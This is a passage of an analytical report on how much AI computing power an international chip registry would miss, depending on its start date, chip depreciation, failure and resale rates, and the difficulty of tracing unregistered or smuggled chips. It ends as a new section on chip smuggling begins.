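Epoch AI's own numbers support its remark that the last two years of shipments would be a large majority of the stock even if chips lasted forever. By the end of 2025, chips sold in 2024 and 2025 made up 92% of everything sold since 2022. For 2025 and 2026, the share is 87%. The sales record therefore supports the model's result that an early registry can reach high coverage without depreciation.

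Depreciation does matter for the remainder, but it takes years to have much effect. The next table shows each registry's remainder over time, in millions of H100-equivalents, assuming chips last five years. It also includes a registry that opens in January 2027.

| Registry opened | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2029 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
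| January 2024 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| January 2025 | 6.9 | 6.6 | 5.3 | 0 | 0 |
| January 2026 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 13 | 0 |
| January 2027 | 53 | 53 | 51 | 46 | 33 |

Waiting from January 2023 to January 2024 would have multiplied the remainder by more than five. Waiting another year would have multiplied it by more than four, and each of the two years after that by nearly three. But the latest year of delay adds the most to the remainder, 33 million H100-equivalents, compared with 20 million for all the earlier years together.

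Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents for all its research, training and products at the end of 2025. A registry opened in January 2024 would now have 97% coverage but would still be missing nearly that much computing power. One opened in January 2025 would be missing four times as much.

### How far errors in the data matter

If Epoch AI's estimates were all too high by the same factor, correcting them would shrink the remainder by that factor but leave coverage unchanged, because the factor cancels out. Errors that affect only some years would change coverage slightly. For example, using Huang's figures for Hopper and Blackwell would raise the 2025 registry's coverage at the end of 2025 by two or three percentage points.

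The guess about 2026 sales matters more for the registry opened in January 2026 than for earlier ones. That registry would end the year with 57% coverage if sales doubled and 66% if they tripled. About 20 million chips would remain unregistered in either case.

### Coverage by number of chips

In the model, a registry covered a smaller share of the world's chips than of its computing power. Sales data through September 2025, the end of the last quarter with complete data for every maker, show how large this gap has been in practice.

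| Registry opened | Share of computing power covered | Share of chips covered |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 98% | 95% |
| January 2024 | 90% | 84% |
| January 2025 | 58% | 40% |

After nine months, the 2025 registry would have covered well over half of the computing power but only two-fifths of the chips. The 7.7 million chips in it would have averaged about 1.3 H100-equivalents each, compared with about 0.6 for the 11.6 million outside it.

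The gap is this wide because recent growth has come almost entirely from better chips. Between the third quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the computing power sold per quarter rose by a factor of 2.9, while the number of chips rose by only 20%. Sales of some cheaper models were ending. Google bought about 360,000 of its small TPU v5e chips, each with a fifth of the computing power of an H100, in the third quarter of 2024 and none a year later. By the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, Broadcom was shipping about 800,000 TPUs a quarter, equivalent to 2 million H100s, or 2.5 per TPU.

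The share of computing power better measures what a violator could do, while the share of chips better measures how much work inspectors have left. Old chips are harder to hide, which partly offsets that work. A B200 is rated at 1,200 watts and an A100 at 400, but the B200 does about eight times as much computing, so A100s need about 2.7 times as much electricity to supply the same computing power.

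Each maker's share also depends on whether one counts chips or computing capacity. Bruegel's *Stack battles* (2026) puts Nvidia at roughly half of the world's installed AI chips but as much as two-thirds of installed computing capacity, which fits Epoch AI's sales data. A pilot registry that included only Nvidia would therefore cover a larger share of computing capacity, measured in H100-equivalents, than of chips. It would miss Google's TPUs, which Google mostly keeps for itself and its cloud customers.

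### Chips that a US-led registry would miss

Four of the five makers in the table are American, and a US rule could require all four to register their chips. Huawei, the fifth, would presumably refuse. It accounted for 3.4% of the computing power sold in 2024 and 4.1% in the first nine months of 2025, so a registry without its chips could have covered at most about 96% of the computing power sold in those periods.

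That ceiling is likely to rise. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Nvidia sells a little over 60% of the world total, so 4% of Nvidia's output is about 2.5% of the world's. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's main problem is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory. Its most powerful chip delivers roughly half the performance of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

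The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reaches a similar result by a different method. It assumes that Huawei makes 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027, and finds that Huawei's output would still fall from 5% of Nvidia's to 4% and then 2%. The think tank calls these assumptions very aggressive and says the 2025 figure is double the highest public estimates. Epoch AI's table now lists exactly 800,000 Huawei chips for 2025, so the assumption looks about right for that year at least. Epoch AI has also since started to track Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker. Its chips are missing from the totals here, and including them would lower the ceiling a little.

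A ceiling of 96% or 97% hardly affects coverage but has a larger effect on the remainder. Huawei's sales come to about 0.5 million H100-equivalents in 2025 and up to 0.8 million in 2026. For a registry opened in January 2025, counting these chips as unregistered would raise the remainder from 6.9 million to about 8.2 million and lower coverage from 87% to 84%. At recent growth rates and with a five-year chip life, the remainder shrinks only if a registry misses less than about 1% of new computing power. Huawei's share alone is above that in 2026 and may still be near it in 2028. Without China's cooperation, the amount of computing power outside a US-led registry would probably keep growing for some years, even as the registry's coverage approached the ceiling.

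A rule that depended on where chips are, instead of who makes them, could cover a much smaller share of the world's AI computing power. According to Epoch AI, customs and production records show that 72% of that computing power has ended up in the United States since 2022 and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. A US registry that covered only chips on American soil could never get far above 72% unless that share rose. If it had opened in January 2025, it would have reached about 63% by the end of 2026.

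Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives a different figure for China, based on who owns the chips. It estimates that Chinese companies held just over 5% of the world's computing power at the end of 2025, less than any one of the top American cloud companies. The estimate excludes smuggled chips, which may explain part of the difference, and chips abroad that Chinese companies rent. Whichever figure is more accurate, Chinese buyers hold both Nvidia and Huawei chips. A US registry could record the Nvidia chips at their first sale but would have trouble following them afterwards.

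### If chip sales slow down

Chip sales grew about sixfold in 2023 and now grow 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth is still slowing, but the trend isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales through its quarter ending in July 2026.

Funding may limit growth before technology does. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, and Epoch AI expects total AI investment to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. It sees no guarantee that investment will keep growing this fast after that. Others expect construction to speed up. In *Datacenters 2027*, Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) defend a forecast of 43 gigawatts of new data centers in 2027 against an investor's guess of about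 25. They count more than 24 gigawatts already in advanced construction for delivery that year.

Even if spending stopped growing, the computing power sold each year would still rise, because AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective a year. The table shows what this would mean for a registry that opens in January 2027 and records every chip sold from then on. The last column shows the results if chips never retired, rather than retiring after five years.

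| Yearly sales after 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2029 | End of 2030 | End of 2030, no retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grow 2.5 times a year | 61% | 85% | 95% | 98% | 98% |
| Grow 1.3 times a year (flat spending) | 45% | 66% | 79% | 89% | 83% |
| Stay at the 2026 total | 38% | 56% | 68% | 80% | 71% |

With flat spending, the registry needs about four years to reach roughly 90% coverage, compared with a little over two at recent growth rates. As in the model, retirement also has a larger effect when growth is slower. It adds less than one percentage point to coverage by the end of 2030 if the boom continues, almost six if spending is flat, and nine if sales stop growing altogether.

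In all three cases, the remainder is 53 million H100-equivalents on opening day and 33 million at the end of 2030. But the effect of waiting another year, until January 2028, depends on sales in 2027. The delay would leave an extra 82 million H100-equivalents unregistered if sales grow 2.5 times that year, but only 33 million if they stay at the 2026 level.

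## What company depreciation schedules say about the life of AI chips

A registry opened in January 2027 would miss 53 million H100-equivalents, and that number can fall only as old chips retire or someone finds them. Companies that own AI chips publish the accounting life of their servers, now usually five or six years, which looks like a forecast of when the chips will retire. The investor Michael Burry, known from *The Big Short*, argues that two or three years is closer to the truth. About 51 million of the 53 million would still work at the end of 2029 if every chip lasted six years, but none would if every chip lasted three.

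### How straight-line depreciation works

A company that buys a $30,000 chip pays for it at once but spreads the cost over the years it expects to use the chip. Under straight-line depreciation, the method most large buyers use, the charge is the same every year:

yearly charge = (cost − expected resale value) / accounting life

If the company expects to get nothing for the chip at the end, the choice of accounting life has these effects:

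| Accounting life | Yearly charge | Value on the books after 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $10,000 | $0 |
| 5 years | $6,000 | $12,000 |
| 6 years | $5,000 | $15,000 |

The charges add up to $30,000 in every case. Assuming a longer life raises reported profits in the early years and lowers them in the later ones, but it doesn't affect how long the chip lasts.

Cooper (2026) points out in *Hyperscaler depreciation* that expected resale value can hide differences between companies. Suppose one company plans to sell a $30,000 chip after three years for $12,000. It writes off only $18,000, or $6,000 a year, the same yearly charge as a company that keeps the chip for five years and then throws it away. But the first company's chip leaves its books after three years and is then used by someone else.

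Companies can also revise their estimate of a chip's life. After two years on a six-year schedule, the chip is still worth $20,000 on the books. If the company then cuts the life to five years, it leaves its earlier accounts unchanged and spreads that $20,000 over the three years left, so the yearly charge rises from $5,000 to about $6,700.

Under US accounting rules, the accounting life of equipment is the period over which its current owner expects to use it. Two companies can therefore correctly assign different lives to the same chip. This is a problem for a registry because a chip's service life also includes its use by every later owner.

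### Accounting lives since 2020

The current figures below come from the latest annual reports as of October 2026, which Sean (2026), in *GPU Depreciation Explained*, compared.

| Company | Current accounting life of servers | Main changes since 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 5 to 6 years | 3 to 4 years in 2020, 5 in 2022, 6 in 2024, then back to 5 for some equipment in 2025 |
| Microsoft | 2 to 6 years | 4 to 6 years in July 2022 |
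| Alphabet | Generally 6 years | 4 to 6 years in 2023 |
| Meta | 5 to 5.5 years | 4 to 4.5 and then 5 years in 2022, 5.5 for most equipment in 2025 |
| CoreWeave | 6 years | 5 to 6 years in 2023 |

According to Cooper, Oracle has also lengthened the period over which it depreciates its servers, and the big cloud companies now usually use five or six years, up from three or four.

The companies mostly credited better engineering. Amazon attributed its 2022 extension to improvements in its hardware, software and data center designs, in a passage that Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes* reproduces. Hudson Labs' *Microsoft Extended Server Useful Life From 4 to 6 Years* records that Microsoft gave similar reasons, citing advances in technology and its investment in software that made its equipment more efficient to operate.

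These reasons had little to do with AI chips. theCUBE Research's *Resetting GPU Depreciation* notes that companies moved to six years before the huge spending on AI hardware, so they applied to AI chips a schedule worked out for ordinary servers. Data Center Frontier's *Meta Will Run its Servers For Up to 5 Years* reports that when Meta went to five years in 2022, it left out its AI servers because AI was changing too fast. None of the companies in the table lists AI chips separately in its annual report. A six-year figure may therefore be an average of web servers that will last eight years and AI chips that will last four, or the other way round.

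CoreWeave is the best test of the five because it specializes in renting out AI chips. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that its lenders also negotiated six-year straight-line depreciation, with no resale value at the end. But two of CoreWeave's competitors used shorter periods in 2025, five years at Lambda and four at Nebius. theCUBE Research expects the large cloud companies to settle on five years as AI chips take up more of their spending.

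The best-known disagreement is between Amazon and Meta. On January 1, 2025, Amazon cut the life of some of its servers and networking equipment from six years to five, while Meta raised the life of most of its own to five and a half. Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* attribute the cut to the faster pace of technology development, especially in AI and machine learning. In 2025, the cut added $1.4 billion to Amazon's depreciation, and Meta's extension reduced its depreciation by $2.9 billion.

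Amazon doesn't say which equipment it moved to five years, but the added charge gives a rough upper limit on how much. Going from six years to five raises the yearly depreciation charge by a thirtieth of the purchase price, or by more if Amazon has already depreciated part of the equipment. An extra $1.4 billion therefore implies at most about $42 billion of equipment, averaged over the year. Amazon (2026) listed servers and networking equipment that had cost $113 billion at the end of 2024 and $172 billion a year later, so the shorter life probably applied to less than a third of this equipment.

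### Burry's $176 billion

In November 2025 Burry accused the large cloud companies of inflating their profits by depreciating their hardware over too many years, which he called "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". He estimated that they would understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. According to The National Law Review's *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (2025), the figure is based on the gap between the companies' four-to-six-year schedules and the two to three years that Burry thinks the hardware lasts before it needs replacing.

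With a three-year life, the yearly depreciation charge is a third of the purchase price, and with a six-year life it is a sixth. The difference is a sixth of the price in each of the first three years. Burry's total of $176 billion is about $59 billion a year, so it would take roughly $350 billion of equipment, all less than three years old. *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race* (Tully, 2026) cites a Bloomberg estimate of AI capital spending that rises from $250 billion in 2024 to $650 billion in 2026, although much of this pays for things other than chips. Burry's total is therefore plausible if the assumed equipment lives are, but those are disputed.

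Even if Burry is right, the longer schedules only delay the expense. A company that writes off a chip over six years instead of three records lower charges for the first three years and higher ones for the next three. The total understatement looks so large because the companies buy more equipment each year, and new chips are in the years when the charge is too low.

Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate its chips over four to six years because they have found that the chips last and stay in use that long. Nvidia has an obvious interest in the answer, and it cites the same schedules Burry was attacking, so its reply is only as credible as the records of use behind it. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued in November 2026 that software can keep even old hardware productive for longer.

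Accountants have mostly objected to the word "fraud". The National Law Review points out that a change in accounting life is a change of estimate, which auditors can check, rather than the correction of an error. Cooper says that a company that assumes too long a life will eventually have to report the difference as a loss, so managers have some reason to be realistic. I think that reason is weak while profits are growing and the loss is years away.

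### A chip can lose money and still be worth running

Chris Brightman of the investment firm Research Affiliates has made the most detailed case that AI chips have a short life. In figures that Tully reports, an H100 earned $36,000 in its second year but lost more than $4,400 in its fourth. Brightman concludes that AI hardware loses its value in about three years, although he accepts that it can keep running much longer.

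He counts a chip as obsolete when its revenue no longer covers its running costs, its depreciation and the cost of the money tied up in it. But the owner has already spent the purchase price and can't get it back by switching the chip off. Suppose an old chip brings in $10,000 a year and costs $6,000 to run, while depreciation and financing come to another $8,000. On paper it loses $4,000 a year. Switching it off would double the loss to $8,000, because the owner would give up the $4,000 it earns above its running costs.

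An owner who is short of electricity may replace a chip that still works, because a newer chip does more computing with the same power. Brightman explains the fast turnover at the largest companies this way. A buyer with spare electricity could still use a chip removed for this reason.

Rajgopal (2026) draws the same distinction in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, arguing that old chips that still work don't prove the accounting is right, because a chip can be economically obsolete while still running. Burry could therefore be right about profits and Nvidia right about how long customers keep their chips.

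### What companies have reported since

The annual reports published since Burry's accusation haven't moved toward his figures. Amazon kept its range of five to six years in February 2026, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, repeated it in his letter to shareholders. Microsoft's range starts at two years, but it was the same in 2024. The company's big change in 2026 was raising the life of its data centers and office buildings from 15 years to 25, as PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* (2026) describes.

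Write-downs offer little support for Burry either. Amazon recorded about $1.3 billion of asset impairments in 2025, but the $610 million in the last quarter came mainly from physical stores. A more relevant charge came in late 2024, a year before Burry spoke up, when Amazon decided to retire some equipment early. That cost it about $920 million, and Deep Quarry reports that Amazon expected a further $0.6 billion reduction in operating income in 2025. Some equipment clearly does leave service ahead of schedule, but we can't tell from the charge alone how much of the retired equipment was AI chips, or whether Amazon scrapped or sold it.

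The small number of write-downs is weaker evidence than it looks. Rajgopal explains that US rules require a company to write equipment down only if the cash it expects from using and selling the equipment falls below the equipment's book value. Companies usually apply this test to groups of assets, so profitable new chips can offset outclassed old ones in the same group. A write-down also changes only a chip's value in the accounts, and the chip can keep running afterward.

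It is also too early to tell from company accounts how long AI chips last. At least a third of Amazon's servers and networking equipment at the end of 2025, measured by cost, had arrived that year. Nvidia began shipping the H100 in 2022, so no H100 has reached the end of a six-year schedule.

In 2026, Meta extended how long it runs some non-AI servers to seven years, CTech reports, at a time when memory chips were scarce and new servers were hard to get. Owners of AI chips would probably also run them for longer if a halt closed the chip factories.

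### What a registry can take from the dispute

Accounting lives are reasonable evidence of how long large companies plan to keep their equipment as better chips come out, but poor evidence that a chip has left the working stock. Amazon's totals for property and equipment include assets that it has fully written off, so a chip can be worth nothing on the books and still be in a rack. Cloud companies kept three older Nvidia models for about seven to nine years, and *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) found that none of the three models was retired because the chips had stopped working.

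A chip that is no longer competitive can also train models. According to theCUBE Research, a chip typically trains large models for its first two years, serves demanding customers for the next two, and then does cheaper background work. Somebody breaking a halt could put it back to training.

A short economic life could make enforcement harder. If Burry is right and chips lose most of their value within three years, large companies will want to get rid of them sooner, and buyers who want to avoid attention can get them cheaply. The authority would then have to trace more unregistered chips through more owners.

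Three years is therefore the wrong value of L for estimating the untracked remainder, even if it is right for calculating company profits. Five or six years is safer but may still be too short.

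## How long AI chips stay in use: failure, replacement and resale

A chip's first owner may remove it because it breaks, because a newer chip could use its space and electricity, or because someone else offers a good price for it. The stock of working chips shrinks only if the removed chip then stops working for good. Technicians can often get a faulty chip running again, and a replaced chip can work for years somewhere else.

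### Faults are common and dead chips are rare

Most public failure data come from large training runs, which can stop when a single chip has a fault. Operators therefore count interruptions, and one faulty chip can cause several.

The best-known case is Meta's training of Llama 3, its 2024 language model. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites Meta's count of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 H100s. According to *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026), the GPUs and the links between them caused 30% of the interruptions, and the GPUs' memory caused 17%. Together that is about 197 interruptions, which gives a yearly rate of

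197 × (365 / 54) / 16,384 = 8%

or eight interruptions for every 100 chips. It doesn't mean that eight chips in 100 died.

Meta's newer figures are lower. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs with 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. If each server holds eight GPUs, as in Meta's older clusters, that is about 10 interruptions per 100 chips a year. Faults in the GPUs or their memory caused about a third of these, or three per 100 chips a year. Numerical errors and corrupted data caused another 37 interruptions, all of which Meta traced to seven servers.

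*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) tracked Meta's two older clusters, which had 24,000 A100s between them, for 11 months. It found 6.5 failures per 1,000 server-days in the larger cluster and 2.34 in the smaller, or 30 and 11 failures per 100 chips a year. These rates include network and file-system problems. Meta also replaced GPUs about three times as often in the larger cluster, possibly because it used them more heavily. Chips of the same age can therefore differ considerably in how soon they need replacing.

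Lablup, a company that makes software for running GPU clusters, studied 504 Nvidia B200 chips in 2025. It recorded 17 failures in 55 days. Ten of them produced a GPU error code, a rate of about 13 per 100 chips a year. For each of those ten errors, Nvidia's standard first step is to restart the program, reset the GPU or reboot the server rather than replace the chip.

*Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from training failures, cites evidence that restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures in 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, but 73% in a study of 256 GPUs. Because these rates differ so much, no single conversion factor can turn a count of interruptions into a count of dead chips.

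A few studies give a better idea of how many chips are lost. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) examined 855 days of data from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Its 848 A40 and A100 GPUs logged 63,253 errors, about 32 per GPU per year, but one GPU produced nearly all of the most common type. Only six GPUs had uncorrectable memory errors of the kind that usually leads to replacement, and four had failures in the mechanism that swaps bad memory rows for spare ones. Cui and colleagues think the operators probably replaced these GPUs. If so, Delta lost 0.3% to 0.5% of its GPUs a year to these faults, depending on how many GPUs had both. It may have lost others to different faults. Delta's GPUs were also busy only about half the time, so a more heavily used training cluster would probably lose more.

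Much older chips also hold up fairly well. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DumpsterCluster*, bought 128 second-hand V100s, the Nvidia model before the A100, and ran them for a year. They logged 58 incidents, and resets fixed 50 of them. The other eight were failed parts: five ordinary processors, two network cards and one GPU. That is a GPU failure rate of 0.8% a year, though with only one failure the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower. The team had also stress-tested the chips beforehand and rejected the weak ones.

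### The Titan supercomputer

Titan, which ran at Oak Ridge National Laboratory from 2012 to 2019, provides the longest and most pessimistic record. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that computing hardware depreciates at 0.3 a year. It takes this rate from an average time to failure of about 2.8 years for Titan's GPUs, since 1/2.8 is roughly 0.3.

That rate is far too high for the stock as a whole. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) analyzed more than 100,000 GPU-years of service, so a failure rate of 0.3 a year would have meant about 30,000 failures. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) counts 4,220 failures among the 19,319 GPUs installed before 2016 and only a few among the newer ones. That is about 4% a year. The most likely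 explanation for the gap is that 2.8 years is the average age of only the chips that failed, which leaves out the 78% of older GPUs with no recorded failure.

Even the 4% figure is partly the result of a faulty component. Oak Ridge National Laboratory traced the wave of failures that began in 2016 to corrosion, made worse by heat, in one resistor on the circuit boards. One of the two main types of failure peaked at an age of about 3.5 years, which could be mistaken for chips wearing out. Another model could have a similar defect, and nobody would know until the chips were a few years old.

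The table puts all of these records on the same yearly basis.

| Chips | What the count includes | Events per 100 chips a year |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's larger A100 cluster | Hardware and system failures of all kinds | 30 |
| Meta's smaller A100 cluster | Hardware and system failures of all kinds | 11 |
| 504 B200s | Faults with a GPU error code | 13 |
| Llama 3's H100s | Interruptions from GPUs, their links and their memory | 8 |
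| Meta's 32,000-GPU job | Interruptions from GPUs and their memory | 3 |
| Titan | GPU failures, which often led to replacement | 4 |
| Second-hand V100s | Dead GPUs | 0.8 |
| Delta's A40s and A100s | GPUs with serious memory faults, probably replaced | 0.3 to 0.5 |

It seems fair to guess that 1% or 2% of a normal model's chips fail permanently each year, and 4% for a model with a defect like Titan's. At 1% a year, about 95% of a batch would still work after five years, and at 4%, about 82%.

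Some evidence suggests higher rates. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failures at IBM of 2% to 5% a month, many of which needed repair by the vendor. That would be 24% to 60% a year, but the figure covers hardware in general, and repaired machines return to use. H100s may also be more fragile than A100s. *Leto* cites a study in which H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU as A100s, perhaps because they have more memory.

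New clusters also tend to fail more often at first. The developers of BlueLM, a small language model, cut their cluster's hardware failure rate from 2% to 0.1% a day by fixing recurring problems, according to *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025). Machines that had failed before were more likely to fail again, even after repair, so the developers kept them out of large training runs. A machine that is too unreliable to train a large model alongside thousands of others can still be fine for smaller jobs.

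The companies that run the largest fleets could settle the question of how long AI chips stay in use. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) mentions that Meta tracks how often it swaps out hardware. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) describes a cluster of more than 10,000 GPUs. Its operator sends hardware with confirmed faults for repair or back to the manufacturer, but keeps the total number of memory-repair failures confidential.

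### Why owners remove chips that still work

If so few chips fail, most of those that leave a data center must still work. Titan used more than 30,000 GPUs but had room for only 18,688 at a time. Over 11,000 must therefore have left before it shut down, more than twice the number of recorded failures.

Disk drives show the same pattern on a larger scale. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) follows the drives in service at the storage company Backblaze at the start of each year from 2018 to 2025. Across these overlapping yearly groups, 20,552 drives failed and 92,617 left service without failing. Unlike chips, disks have moving parts, so failure may well account for an even smaller share of chip removals.

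Owners who remove working chips seem to do so only after several years. Zeoli found that cloud companies kept three older Nvidia models for about seven to nine years. An individual chip may have been in use for less time, because a company can keep buying a model for years after its launch. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia began shipping the A100 in June 2020 and was near the end of selling it in September 2023. In December 2026, the oldest A100s are therefore about six and a half years old, and many others are only four or five.

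Cao and colleagues give a much shorter figure, writing that data centers typically retire GPUs after about three years, in line with warranty periods. This is hard to reconcile with the cloud companies' record, and the paper gives no count of retired chips to support it. Even if the figure is right, their own cluster shows that others keep using the chips after data centers retire them.

### A shortage of computing power keeps old chips running

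Demand for H100s held firm or grew, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, although before late 2025 people in the industry had expected H100 rents to fall considerably as Blackwell chips became widely available. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and some customers renewed their contracts for another four years. An H100 bought in 2023 would be seven years old at the end of such a contract.

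An H100 rented continuously at $2.35 an hour earns about $20,600 a year. If it draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, and electricity costs 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, its power costs about $1,300 a year. An owner would switch it off only if they were very short of space or electricity.

A100s were still in demand too. PC Gamer reported that CoreWeave's co-founder Brannin McBee described "incredibly robust demand" going back to the A100's generation. McBee has an interest in that being true, because CoreWeave rents out old chips and depreciates them over six years, but its customers were also accepting tougher terms. In April 2026, the investor Tunguz reported that CoreWeave had raised its prices by 20% and its minimum contract from one year to three.

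The shortage could last. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for AI output was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to supply it was growing 3.4-fold. Epoch AI considers these estimates highly uncertain, and a fall in AI spending would quickly ease the shortage.

Limits on electricity, however, give owners a reason to replace chips sooner. An owner who can't get more power can replace three A100s with one B200, which draws as much power as the three combined and does about 2.7 times as much computing.

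Whether replacing three A100s with one B200 pays off depends on how much the A100s earn. Tunguz put Blackwell rents at $4.08 an hour, or about $35,700 a year. If A100s rent for $1 an hour, three of them earn $26,300 a year, so replacing them adds about $9,500 a year. A B200 that costs $37,000 would then take almost four years to pay for itself. If A100s rent for 50 cents an hour, it would take less than two years.

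Resale makes replacement more attractive. Cao and colleagues found that an 80-gigabyte A100 sold for about $5,800 second-hand in March 2026. Selling three would cut the payback time from nearly four years to about two. An owner who is short of electricity therefore has a good reason to sell old chips rather than destroy them.

Electricity costs eventually make an old chip uneconomical wherever it is used. At US electricity prices, Cao and colleagues' V100s used about $0.0014 of electricity to produce a million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) with a small model, compared with $0.0006 for an H100. With a model about nine times as large, the V100s used $0.20 of electricity and the H100s about $0.01. Cheap V100s could still have a lower total cost than new hardware for the small model, but not for the large one. Baseten's *GPU Architecture Generations* also notes that newer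 chips are often cheaper for heavy traffic, and that A100s are now occasionally found in low-traffic or older systems.

### What happens to the chips that owners sell

Second-hand prices give some idea of which chips people are likely to throw away. Cao and colleagues collected these for March 2026:

| Chip | Launch price | Second-hand price |
|---|---|---|
| V100, 16 GB | $10,000 in 2018 | $60 |
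| A100, 40 GB | $12,000 in 2020 | $1,900 |
| A100, 80 GB | – | $5,800 |
| H100 | – | $18,500 |

They fitted a curve to the V100 and the smaller A100:

price = launch price × e^(−(t/τ)^β)

Here t is the time since launch in months, τ sets how long the price holds up, and β sets how sharply it then falls. Both chips have a β well above 1, so their prices fall faster as they age. For the A100, τ is 61.7 months and β is 4.66, which would put its price at about $500 by December 2026. I doubt it fell that far if demand was as strong as CoreWeave claims. The curve describes past listings and doesn't account for a shortage.

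A working H100 that sells for $18,500 or an A100 that sells for $1,900 is far too valuable to scrap. At $60, a V100 may not be worth the trouble of removing, testing and shipping, so scrapping probably becomes common at around that price, roughly eight years after launch. Even then, there is a market. Cao and colleagues paid $215 and $170 per V100 in two purchases in 2024, and by 2026 a buyer could build a complete 128-chip cluster for about $22,000.

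There seems to be no public count of how many AI chips owners have scrapped. Cao and colleagues' carbon estimates include a case in which unsold chips would have gone to landfill, but that is an assumption, not a measurement. A chip returned to the manufacturer isn't necessarily scrapped, since the manufacturer may be able to repair it.

### A range for service life

A service life of five to ten years fits this evidence best, with seven or eight as a middle estimate. The large cloud companies plan to use their servers for at least about five years, and six-year-old A100s still sell for thousands of dollars. V100s are nearly worthless about eight years after launch and expensive to run on large models, so most chips probably won't stay in use much beyond ten years. Epoch AI's figure of three to six years looks too short for the stock of chips as a whole, though it may be reasonable for a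 chip's time with its first owner.

The retirement curve probably lies between the model's two extremes. A constant retirement rate of 0.25 a year removes too many young chips, because only 1% or 2% a year are likely to fail and owners have little reason to scrap the rest. A fixed life retires all chips of the same age at once, even though their owners pay different prices for electricity and so have reason to retire them at different ages. More likely, a small share of chips is lost each year at first, the number in use falls steeply between ages five and ten, and a few last longer.

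The next table applies this to a registry that opens in January 2027 and misses 53 million H100-equivalents. The last row assumes that no chips retire before age five and that equal numbers retire at each age from five to ten. Figures are in millions of H100-equivalents still untracked.

| Service life | End of 2030 | End of 2031 | End of 2033 | End of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 5 years | 33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
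| Exactly 7 years | 51 | 46 | 0 | 0 |
| Spread from 5 to 10 years | 49 | 42 | 21 | 3 |

Early failures would lower the last two rows by only about 8% after four years if 2% of chips fail each year. The assumed service life matters much more. At the end of 2031, the untracked remainder is zero with a five-year life but 42 million with the more realistic spread of service lives. An authority that had planned on five years would think none remained when about four-fifths of the old computing power still worked.

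All of this assumes that factories keep making new chips.

### Nobody records the end of an unregistered chip

Even if these estimates are right on average, an inspector can't use them to find out what happened to a particular chip. Owners have to report the sale or destruction of a registered chip, but they can sell an unregistered one online or send it to a recycler without telling any authority. If the recycler shreds the board, the serial number is destroyed too.

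Suppose a company bought 10,000 H100s in 2024 and never registered them. In 2033, an inspector finds 2,000 still running, and the company says it scrapped the rest. If chips last between five and ten years, about 20% of a nine-year-old batch should still work, so the inspector would expect to find about 2,000. But if they last between five and twelve years, about 4,300 should still work, and the company could be hiding about 2,300 of them. The inspector can't tell which range is right for this company's chips.

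Resale makes the search harder. If the company says it sold 3,000 of the missing chips in 2029, the inspector has to find the buyer, who may have sold them again or gone out of business. Under the draft treaty, a chip counts as working until monitors certify its destruction. This rule would prevent the problem for chips the authority already knows about. Applied to chips that disappeared years earlier, it would leave the authority with a long list of chips counted as working, many of them scrapped long ago, and no way to tell which ones still exist.

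## Chips diverted to China, and what an untracked remainder could train

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have taken hundreds of thousands of them there. If an ordinary company has lost track of old chips, an inspector can ask for its records, but the buyer of a smuggled chip has good reason not to answer. Diverted chips are therefore the best existing example of an untracked remainder that people are hiding on purpose.

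### How many chips smugglers have moved

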